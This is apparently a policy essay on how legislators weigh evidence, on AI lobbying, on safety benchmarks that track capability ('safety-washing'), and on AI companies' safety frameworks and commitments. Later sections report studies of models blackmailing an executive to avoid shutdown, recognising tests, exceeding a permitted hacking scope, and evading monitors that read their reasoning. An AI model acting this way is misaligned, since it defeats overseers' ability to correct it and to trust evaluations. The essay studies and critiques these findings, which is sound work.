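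Learning from experts doesn't require much prior knowledge. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* reports that legislators' beliefs about what policies would cost were inaccurate and biased, but became more accurate after legislators saw expert research. Legislators largely resembled the public in how much they knew and how readily they learned.

Lee gave officials sound evidence, so the survey could not show whether they would have resisted unsound evidence. An experiment described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* came closer to testing that. Four researchers showed 232 elected local officials real evidence on policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Some officials saw strong evidence, from several studies with large samples, and others saw weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence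 raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

The experiment is the best sign so far that officials without scientific training can tell good evidence from bad, but its weak evidence was easy to recognise because it came from one small programme. A company's safety test may involve thousands of questions and several models and still measure the wrong thing. An official who has learned to trust large samples would have no reason to doubt such a test.

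Who delivers the evidence matters too. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in 5,678 Spanish municipalities. It tested whether local governments would improve their town's Wikipedia page, which earlier research had found to attract tourists. The researchers chose this policy because it was cheap, effective and politically neutral. Local governments received the same findings from a think tank or newspaper on their own side of politics, from one on the opposite side, or from a researcher with no obvious politics. A control group received nothing. The researchers then tracked changes to the Wikipedia pages, so they measured whether governments adopted the policy, not only whether they clicked on the evidence.

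Governments that heard from a think tank on their own side were over 65 per cent more likely than the control group to adopt the policy. Those that heard from the other side behaved much like the control group. The neutral researcher had about half the effect of a friendly think tank, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from either group. Officials opened the full information equally often regardless of who sent it, so an experiment that counted only clicks would have missed the effect.

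If Spanish mayors ignore advice about Wikipedia because of which newspaper printed it, members of Congress may well ignore advice about AI because of who gives it. They could reject a sound finding solely because they distrust the group behind it, or accept an empty claim because it came from an ally.

### How one briefing reaches two legislators

Legislators often trust other legislators more than any other messenger. When a member who hasn't studied a bill follows a colleague who has, political scientists call it cue-taking. Cue-taking is hard to measure because legislators befriend people who already agree with them, so friends may vote alike without having influenced each other.

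Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* reports two experiments in an unnamed southern state legislature. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer describes working there as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. In 2015, about 75 of the roughly 100 members of the lower house agreed to a meeting. Zelizer had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each member, with a page of research on each and about 15 minutes of discussion in all. For every 20 legislators briefed on a bill, roughly one more cosponsored it. The effect is modest, but the random choice of bills makes it likely that the briefing caused it.

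Most members shared a suite with one or two others, usually friends from the same party. In 2016 Zelizer repeated the experiment and also looked at the officemates. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, estimated that for every ten legislators whom a briefing persuaded, eight officemates followed. In the 2022 interview Zelizer put the number at about six. The briefings took place in weeks five to eight of a session of about 14 weeks. They began to affect the members who received them around week eight or nine, but affected officemates only around week ten or twelve, as if the officemates had waited to see what their colleagues did.

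Zelizer also asked an advocate for veterans, himself a disabled veteran, to give some of the 2016 briefings from the same material. The advocate's briefings had no visible effect, perhaps because legislators discounted someone who obviously wanted the bills to pass. But the comparison with Zelizer's own briefings is weak, because chance could easily account for the difference. According to Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials* (2018), after adjustment for differences between bills and legislators, Zelizer's briefings that year raised cosponsorship by 4.4 percentage points and the advocate's by 0.7, with standard errors of 3.7 and 3.6. Zelizer also did not watch the advocate's meetings and could not be sure that the advocate had kept to the script.

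Veterans' bills are popular and seldom partisan. Zelizer expects much smaller effects on subjects where party leaders and voters already press members, and notes that in other experiments contact from voters moved state legislators about three times as much as these briefings did. AI bills used to be more like veterans' bills than they are now, though many of their technical clauses, such as those on who may audit a model, probably still are.

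Congress has far more staff than a state legislature, but its members also take cues from colleagues. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, studied members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else in Congress was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times a session on the committee's subjects. They had already agreed 73 per cent of the time, which left little room for an increase. The effect was larger between parties than within them. Fong told Grossmann that all such cues together decide somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent of roll-call votes. Fong, who had worked on finance for Senator Mike Lee, used to read each bill and then phone Senator Pat Toomey's staff in case they had noticed something else.

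### When the experts share a source

Cue-taking lets a legislature of several hundred people decide sensibly with only a few experts. One member spends weeks studying a bill, and colleagues with similar aims can adopt the conclusion in a minute. Following several such members is better than following one if they make different mistakes. Suppose five members study AI closely, each reaches the right view 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A colleague who follows the majority will be right 94 per cent of the time.

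That gain disappears if all five learned what they know from the same briefing. If the briefing is right 80 per cent of the time, so is the colleague, but seeing five well-informed people agree makes the colleague feel much surer than that. The five might accept an empty safety claim if they had all heard from the same enthusiastic company, or dismiss a real danger if they had all heard from the same sceptic.

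Cue-taking also hides where a claim came from. A member may discount a lobbyist's assurance that a model is safe, much as legislators may have discounted Zelizer's advocate. When a trusted colleague repeats the assurance, nothing warns the member that it came from a lobbyist, and the colleague may have forgotten who supplied it. A simple remedy is for members to ask informed colleagues whom they talked to as well as what they concluded.

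### What AI companies spend in Washington

A member of Congress who is well informed about AI has very likely talked to AI companies. Six of them (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) together had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025, $ million |
|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 |
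| Amazon | 17.9 |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | 13.1 or 16.6 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 or 10.1 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | just under 3 |

Most of these figures come from Bloomberg, as cited in the newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Raw Story reported the higher totals for Alphabet and Microsoft, which come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The Anthropic figure is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the OpenAI figure is from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* puts the combined total for eight technology companies at $71 million, including ByteDance, Snap and X but not Amazon or Anthropic.

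Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies best known for warning about advanced AI, together spent less than a quarter of Meta's lobbying total, but they are catching up. Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. By the end of June, Anthropic had passed its total for all of 2025. Meta still led the large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

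These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, so they overstate what it spent lobbying on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted only payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work, which came to almost $130 million in 2025. Election spending is larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

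Issue One thinks the lobbying worked, and the newsletter lists friendlier federal policies on data centres and chip exports among the results. The timing fits, but an administration that already wanted to promote American AI might have adopted the same policies anyway. Spending totals also don't show what the lobbyists asked for. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls, among other subjects, and companies that build models don't always want the same rules as companies that sell chips. A legislator who hears from both can learn a good deal from their disagreement. The greater danger is in what all the companies agree on, because no lobbyist will object to it.

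### Right words, wrong meaning

A committee can invite anyone to a hearing, but Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

At the first of those hearings, in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a source correctly but missed its point. He read out a sentence that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

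Legislators can also quote a finding accurately when the finding itself is weak. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff had asked ChatGPT to judge how much of the work in each occupation a machine could do. They were open about this, but a member who repeated the number in a hearing would have been presenting ChatGPT's output as a measurement. A member with no technical training could have found this weakness by asking how the staff had produced the number.

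Others in the debate dismissed warnings without asking how anyone had arrived at them. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In November Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to automate most of an attack on about 30 organisations. Senator Chris Murphy responded by urgently calling for regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him.

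Neither reaction depended on the details of the report. Anthropic had published few technical details, so Murphy could have asked for evidence that outside security experts could examine. LeCun responded by questioning Anthropic's motives, but his own employer, Meta, also had an interest in the outcome. Meta gave away many of its models for anyone to use, so rules on open release would have hurt it more than Anthropic.

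Suspicion of the companies persisted. On 24 October 2026, Axios described Washington's impatience with AI executives. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from POGO, a group that investigates government waste and corruption, reported that the companies' lobbying jumped in the third quarter of 2026, as both parties criticized the industry. A legislator who has lost patience with executives might write stricter rules for them or stop listening when they describe a danger.

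### Are the companies' warnings self-serving?

There are good reasons to be suspicious when AI companies warn about their own products. A company that calls its future products dangerously powerful is also telling investors that they will be powerful. Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals, which have less money for lawyers and testing. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman proposed that a government agency license the most capable models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) also contrasts Altman's early support for broad regulation with the industry's later efforts to avoid it. Someone who expected each new model to be more dangerous would not obviously want less oversight as the models improved.

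That reversal is the most damaging fact on this side, but it has more than one possible explanation. Altman may have exaggerated the danger in 2023. He may also have believed in it all along, but given in to competition or decided that licensing was the wrong remedy.

The strongest evidence of sincerity is that many of the warnings predate the companies. Before OpenAI existed, Altman had written the sentence Blumenthal quoted. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before the company was founded. Scientists with no AI product to sell have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. These people would have had little reason to join in if the warnings were only a sales technique.

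Sincere people can be wrong, so a committee still needs evidence about the danger itself. Some of it comes from experiments that outsiders can repeat. In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of 16 models from several developers. In one version, a model managed email for an invented company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such case in real use. The result supports the claim that models of that time could behave this way under pressure, but the test did not measure how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

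Anthropic released the code for the test, so a sceptical legislator could ask a university group to run it again with a less contrived story. That check would work whatever the company's motives, which are more useful for deciding which claims to check first. An assurance that a product is safe helps to sell it, so it should be among the first checked. A company that publishes a fault in its own model is usually giving evidence against its own interest, which deserves somewhat more trust, although a company that markets itself as the careful one may gain from the admission.

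## Can a model's safety score rise without the model becoming safer?

A company that calls its new model safer than the old one usually points to its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. These scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. The benchmark BBQ, for example, tests for social bias with short questions in which a stereotype suggests an answer. Some questions don't give enough information to answer, and the model should say so. In others the text states the answer, so the model mainly has to read carefully. BBQ includes questions of the second kind only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported its Gemma models' results on them as a safety measure.

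Ren and colleagues suspected that models score higher on many safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. In a 2024 study, they tested this and introduced the narrower, technical meaning of safety-washing.

### How the 2024 study worked

The researchers began with 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They gathered scores for 26 chat models, which developers have trained to converse with users. They also separately analyzed 27 base models, which lack that training. Because each benchmark has its own scale, they adjusted the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.

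Ren and colleagues then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. One number can summarise most of the differences because a model that does well on one capability benchmark tends to do well on the rest. It explained 70.8 per cent of the variation in scores among chat models and 78.3 per cent among base models. The capability scores are meaningful only as comparisons between the models. The strongest chat model in the study, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, and the weakest, a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen, scored −7.56.

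In the last step, Ren and colleagues measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. They first reversed some of the scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Their measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

### An example with five models

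Suppose we score five models on two invented tests, one of truthfulness and one of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). For each test, d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its rank on that test.

| Model | Capability rank | Truthfulness rank | d² | Jailbreak rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
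| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 22 |

Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of models. With five models, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24, or 120. The truthfulness test therefore has a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 with capability, and the jailbreak test has a correlation of 1 − 132/120 = −0.1.

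A funder who sees the 0.9 can infer that a company could probably raise its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model. An applicant who promises a higher score should therefore show that the proposed method raises it when the model's capability stays the same. The funder cannot conclude from the 0.9 that truthfulness is unimportant or that the applicant's method does nothing.

The correlation of −0.1 means that capability does not explain which models did well on the jailbreak test. If a later model scores higher, the cause is probably something other than capability, possibly better protection against jailbreaks. But random scores would also have a correlation with capability near zero, so the funder still has to find out what this test measures.

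Five models are too few for much confidence either way. There are 120 ways to rank them, and five of these give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so unrelated rankings would match this closely about 4 per cent of the time. A sample of 26 models is much better, but it is less informative than it sounds because models from the same developer tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. The chat models in the study came from only eight developers, and eight of the 26 were different sizes of Qwen.

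### Which tests tracked capability

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
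|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long passages, used in research on oversight | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognition of everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 |
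| Unbiased answers when the text leaves the matter open | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Refusal to flatter users by repeating their opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on tests of truthfulness, moral knowledge and human preference mostly rose with capability, as did scores on older tests that use altered or misleading text to confuse a model. Scores on tests of bias and jailbreak resistance mostly did not. More capable models did worse on tests of flattery and weapons knowledge.

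Small choices in a test's design could change the result. TruthfulQA's correlation was 0.81 when models chose from a list of answers, but 0.33 when they wrote their own and a judge checked only whether the answers were true. A model can do well on the second version by declining to comment. The correlation rose to 0.73 when the judge also required answers to be informative.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, provides the clearest example of how a score can mislead. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 per cent confidence, 70 per cent of them are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. It adds the square of the calibration error to a second term, which shrinks as a highly accurate model becomes more accurate. Suppose an old model gives every answer with 70 per cent confidence and is right 60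 per cent of the time. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. A new model gives every answer with 100 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time, so its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The score has improved by more than half, yet both models are overconfident by 10 percentage points. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on one large set of questions, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

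More capable models usually score worse on tests of weapons knowledge, so Ren and colleagues concluded that these tests are not prone to safety-washing. But a correlation of −0.88 also means that the test largely measures general capability, with the scoring reversed. A company could therefore improve its score by making the model more ignorant in general. A funder should check that a method for removing dangerous knowledge leaves the model's other knowledge intact.

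### Should funders reject tests that track capability?

A property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. A hospital's chatbot that invents fewer drug doses is safer for patients, whatever caused the improvement. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, replies that problems closely tied to capability will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should leave them to others and work on problems that will persist. This is a good argument about how to spend a limited research budget, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether the hospital may use today's chatbot. The regulator has every reason to ask how often that chatbot is wrong.

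A high correlation with capability may also mean that researchers have chosen a poor test for an important problem. The best example is scalable oversight, which researchers often test on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that had a correlation of 0.78 with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that many oversight methods are repackaged ways to make models more capable, but they accept in the post that a correlated benchmark may fail to measure the property it was built for. A panel that rejected every oversight project because of GPQA's correlation could dismiss useful work. It would do better to ask applicants for a test in which a weaker supervisor has to catch a stronger model's mistakes.

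The correlation between safety scores and capability can also change with a model's capability and training. The researchers acknowledge that TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models, and they expected sycophancy to follow the same pattern. Among base models, resistance to plain harmful requests fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.66. Among chat models the correlation was only −0.18, so a funder who relied on the figure for one type of model would have misjudged the other.

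Ren and colleagues still defend the correlation as a starting point because they think the alternative, deciding what counts as safety research by argument alone, is worse. Plausible arguments often fail. For example, the arguments for studying jailbreaks and for studying older attacks that alter a model's input text are much the same, but only scores on tests based on the older attacks correlated with capability.

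A low correlation does not show that a test measures safety either, as the researchers themselves say. Almost every model scored close to 100 per cent on MoralChoice, a test of moral beliefs, so its moderate correlation of 0.47 rested on very small differences between scores. One reader of the post suggested reporting how much scores vary across models alongside each correlation, since no company would advertise a tiny gain. Making low correlation a condition of funding would also give researchers a reason to design tests that meet the condition, whether or not the tests measured anything useful.

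Researchers can avoid several of these problems by measuring a single model's safety and capability before and after applying the safety method. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a custom would last. They say that early safety measures in image recognition research accounted for capability, but later researchers drifted back to measures that did not. A funder can enforce the comparison more strongly than custom can, by writing it into the terms of a grant.

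None of this applies to tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a weapon, and Ren and colleagues exclude these tests from their argument. Such a test is supposed to track capability, and its purpose is to warn people, so nobody should be trying to raise the score.

### What researchers found in 2026

The 2024 correlations come from models that are now outdated. Ren and colleagues excluded closed models, which developers do not release for download, from the main analysis for technical reasons. When they added one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it scored clearly above all the others, and companies have since released far more capable models.

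Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a larger study, with 53 open and closed models from 31 families and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Capability tests of the same concept generally ranked the models in a similar order, but safety tests of the same concept often did not. For some pairs of bias or refusal tests, the correlation was close to zero or negative. A company choosing between two refusal tests could therefore rank well on one and poorly on the other. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that are not correlated.

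Their results support Ren and colleagues on the main point. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to each other, although the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning than to other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

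A benchmark's scoring method can affect a model's safety score as much as the questions do. Many safety benchmarks use a second AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five benchmarks based on similar company policies, using all five scoring methods to mark 13 open models' answers to each benchmark's questions. For one set of questions, the benchmark's own method marked 97 per cent of the answers unsafe, while the other four marked 45, 35, 29 and 12 per cent of the same answers unsafe. A company could therefore report a much better score by switching scoring methods, even if its model's answers stayed the same.

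The 97 per cent came from a method that treated almost any answer as unsafe, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded it when they compared models. The safest and least safe models then kept roughly the same rank under every combination of questions and scoring. Models in the middle changed rank, and one adapted for finance moved nine places out of 13. Benchmark results agreed well on which models would help with fraud (average correlation 0.84) but poorly on privacy (0.29). A legislator can reasonably rely on a large difference between two models on a concrete harm. A claim that one model ranks slightly above another, or that a model is "safe" on privacy, needs results from several tests and a full account of how the company scored them.

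Wider reviews suggest that these weaknesses are common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers about 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38 per cent of them based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 68 per cent, the model gave a single reply to a single message, although many people now use AI systems for long conversations or tasks with many steps. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks of all kinds and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A committee told that a model's score rose from 91 to 93 per cent often cannot tell whether the difference is due to chance.

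Desai and colleagues worry that people could use findings like theirs to argue against safety testing altogether. That would be a mistake, because a weak test can still catch a serious fault, and without any tests a legislator could rely only on the company's claims.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these problems would remain even if models behaved the same way in tests and in ordinary use, but increasingly they may not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. As a result, testers could miss dangerous abilities before a company releases a model.

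OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates the difficulty. The company gave models very hard hacking problems and hid a second target in the software that ran the test, outside the area the models had permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted area in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

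A critic replied in the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that the situation was contrived and easy to recognise as a test. In at least half of the runs, the model's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to interpret the results alongside its findings on test awareness.

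The problem became more pressing with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model behaves as intended. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

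A good score is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model breaks its limits in 40 per cent of runs when it treats the situation as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will see failures in 20 per cent of runs. Its successor behaves in the same way but recognises 90 per cent of the tests, so testers see failures in only 4 per cent. The company can truthfully report that failures in testing fell by four-fifths, even though the new model fails just as often in real use.

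GPT-6 Astra's result is still informative. A model may recognise a test and behave just as well outside it, as an honest accountant does when no auditor is present. If the model's reasoning mentioned grading in only about half of the runs, it also stayed within its limits in the other half. Those runs are evidence in OpenAI's favour, unless the model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning. That becomes harder to rule out as models get better at evading monitors that read their reasoning.

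Test awareness also complicates the advice to leave capability-related problems to future progress. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests. If so, a safety score could rise with capability either because the problem is disappearing or because the models notice more often that they are being tested. The correlation would look the same either way, so a funder who moved money elsewhere because of it would be making a serious mistake if the second explanation were true.

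Tests built from real work are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests. In its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI included a simulation based on how its own staff used its coding tool, Codex. Records of what a model did after release are better evidence still, because they show the model in real use. But they arrive only after any harm has happened, and the company usually holds them.

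## Do AI companies keep their published safety promises?

Outsiders can rarely see how a company's model behaves in real use, but they can read the company's promises about managing its risks. Many leading developers now publish a safety framework, which describes how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with a framework by November 2025, a number that had more than doubled that year. Some laws now require these frameworks. Sixteen companies had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, most of them in 2023.

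Companies have kept some of the promises that were specific enough to check, failed to keep others and rewritten several. Many promises are worded so loosely that a company could not break them.

### Twelve safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI. The companies had published the frameworks after AI developers promised to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers wrote 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing the risk, and governance (who decides and who checks).

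A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, and 10 per cent if it barely acknowledges it. Partial, moderate and good coverage get 25, 50 and 75 per cent, and the best coverage gets 90 or 100. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores, two more reviewed them, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

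Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and Nvidia 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. Cohere may have scored lowest partly because it had a different aim. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the testing group METR, notes that Cohere and Nvidia wrote about risks in particular fields of use rather than concentrating only on catastrophes.

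Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the weakest of the four dimensions, although the median score for identifying risks was lower (16 per cent against 17). No company scored above 28 per cent on risk analysis. None said what probability of a given harm it would accept, and none set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1 per cent of jailbreaks.

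Some companies made checkable commitments to re-examine their models, while others made vague ones. Naver, a South Korean company, said it would evaluate its models every three months, or whenever their performance had increased sixfold. Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to use, "may be updated if deemed necessary". Naver would break its commitment if it skipped a quarter, but Google DeepMind could keep to its wording without ever updating its safety cases.

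### Is the field too young to judge?

The researchers offer the main defence of the low scores. They took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which developed their practices over decades, while Anthropic published its first framework only in 2023. They call the criteria aspirational and say low scores may be natural at this stage.

That defence works better for some gaps than for others. To test what was already possible, Stelling and colleagues imagined a company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors. It would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. On governance it would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20, and banks have used many of the missing practices for years. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, for example, although appointing an auditor requires no new science. The imagined company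 would score only 39 per cent on risk analysis, where the companies have a better excuse because reliable ways of measuring these risks may not exist yet.

The 54 per cent may still make AI companies look somewhat better than they are. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers gave the best answer, and a company with weaker models can promise a great deal without expecting to have to act on it.

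SaferAI also has a stake in the standards it applied. The criteria come from a risk-management scheme that Campos and colleagues published in 2025, and three of its authors also worked on the assessment. SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and it need not mean favouritism, since a company that took SaferAI's advice would naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria. But a legislator who doubts that an AI company should manage risk the way a nuclear plant does has more reason to rely on the quoted wording, which anyone can look up, than on the percentages.

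### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the companies had kept their commitments.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the original text. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the passage described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments use broad phrases such as "protecting children".

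| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or tracing AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
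| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

OpenAI scored 83 per cent overall, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43 and Scale AI 40. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI scored 37, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the evidence closed, scored 13. (The paper's text puts Palantir and Scale AI at 37 as well, but the higher figures come from its full table of answers and fit the stated average of 53.)

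Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting them. The average score was either 23 or 17 per cent, because the paper gives Palantir full marks in one place and zero in another. Some companies may have neglected the problem. Others may have kept their defences private, which they had good reason to do and which the commitment did not require them to disclose. Still others largely do not develop models and had little to protect. The scores do not distinguish between these cases. Complete silence is unnecessary, though, because Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme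 for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with controlled access.

The highest score in the table, for marking AI-generated audio and images, is also misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed those questions. Companies with few model weights to guard, by contrast, failed the questions about guarding them. Among the eight companies that make audio or image models, the average for marking was 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment.

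### What published documents can prove

Stelling and colleagues measured how much a company had promised and how firmly, while Wang and colleagues measured whether it had published evidence of keeping its promises. Neither team could see what happened inside the companies. A company that had excellent security but published nothing about it would therefore score zero, and a legislator who trusted the score would dismiss good work.

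Such scores could just as well be too generous. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for naming a danger threshold even if the company had set it too high to catch anything, and for promising an outside audit even if the auditor might lack expertise. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

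Some companies rated themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and required more for information sharing. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but did not say that the program covered its AI systems.

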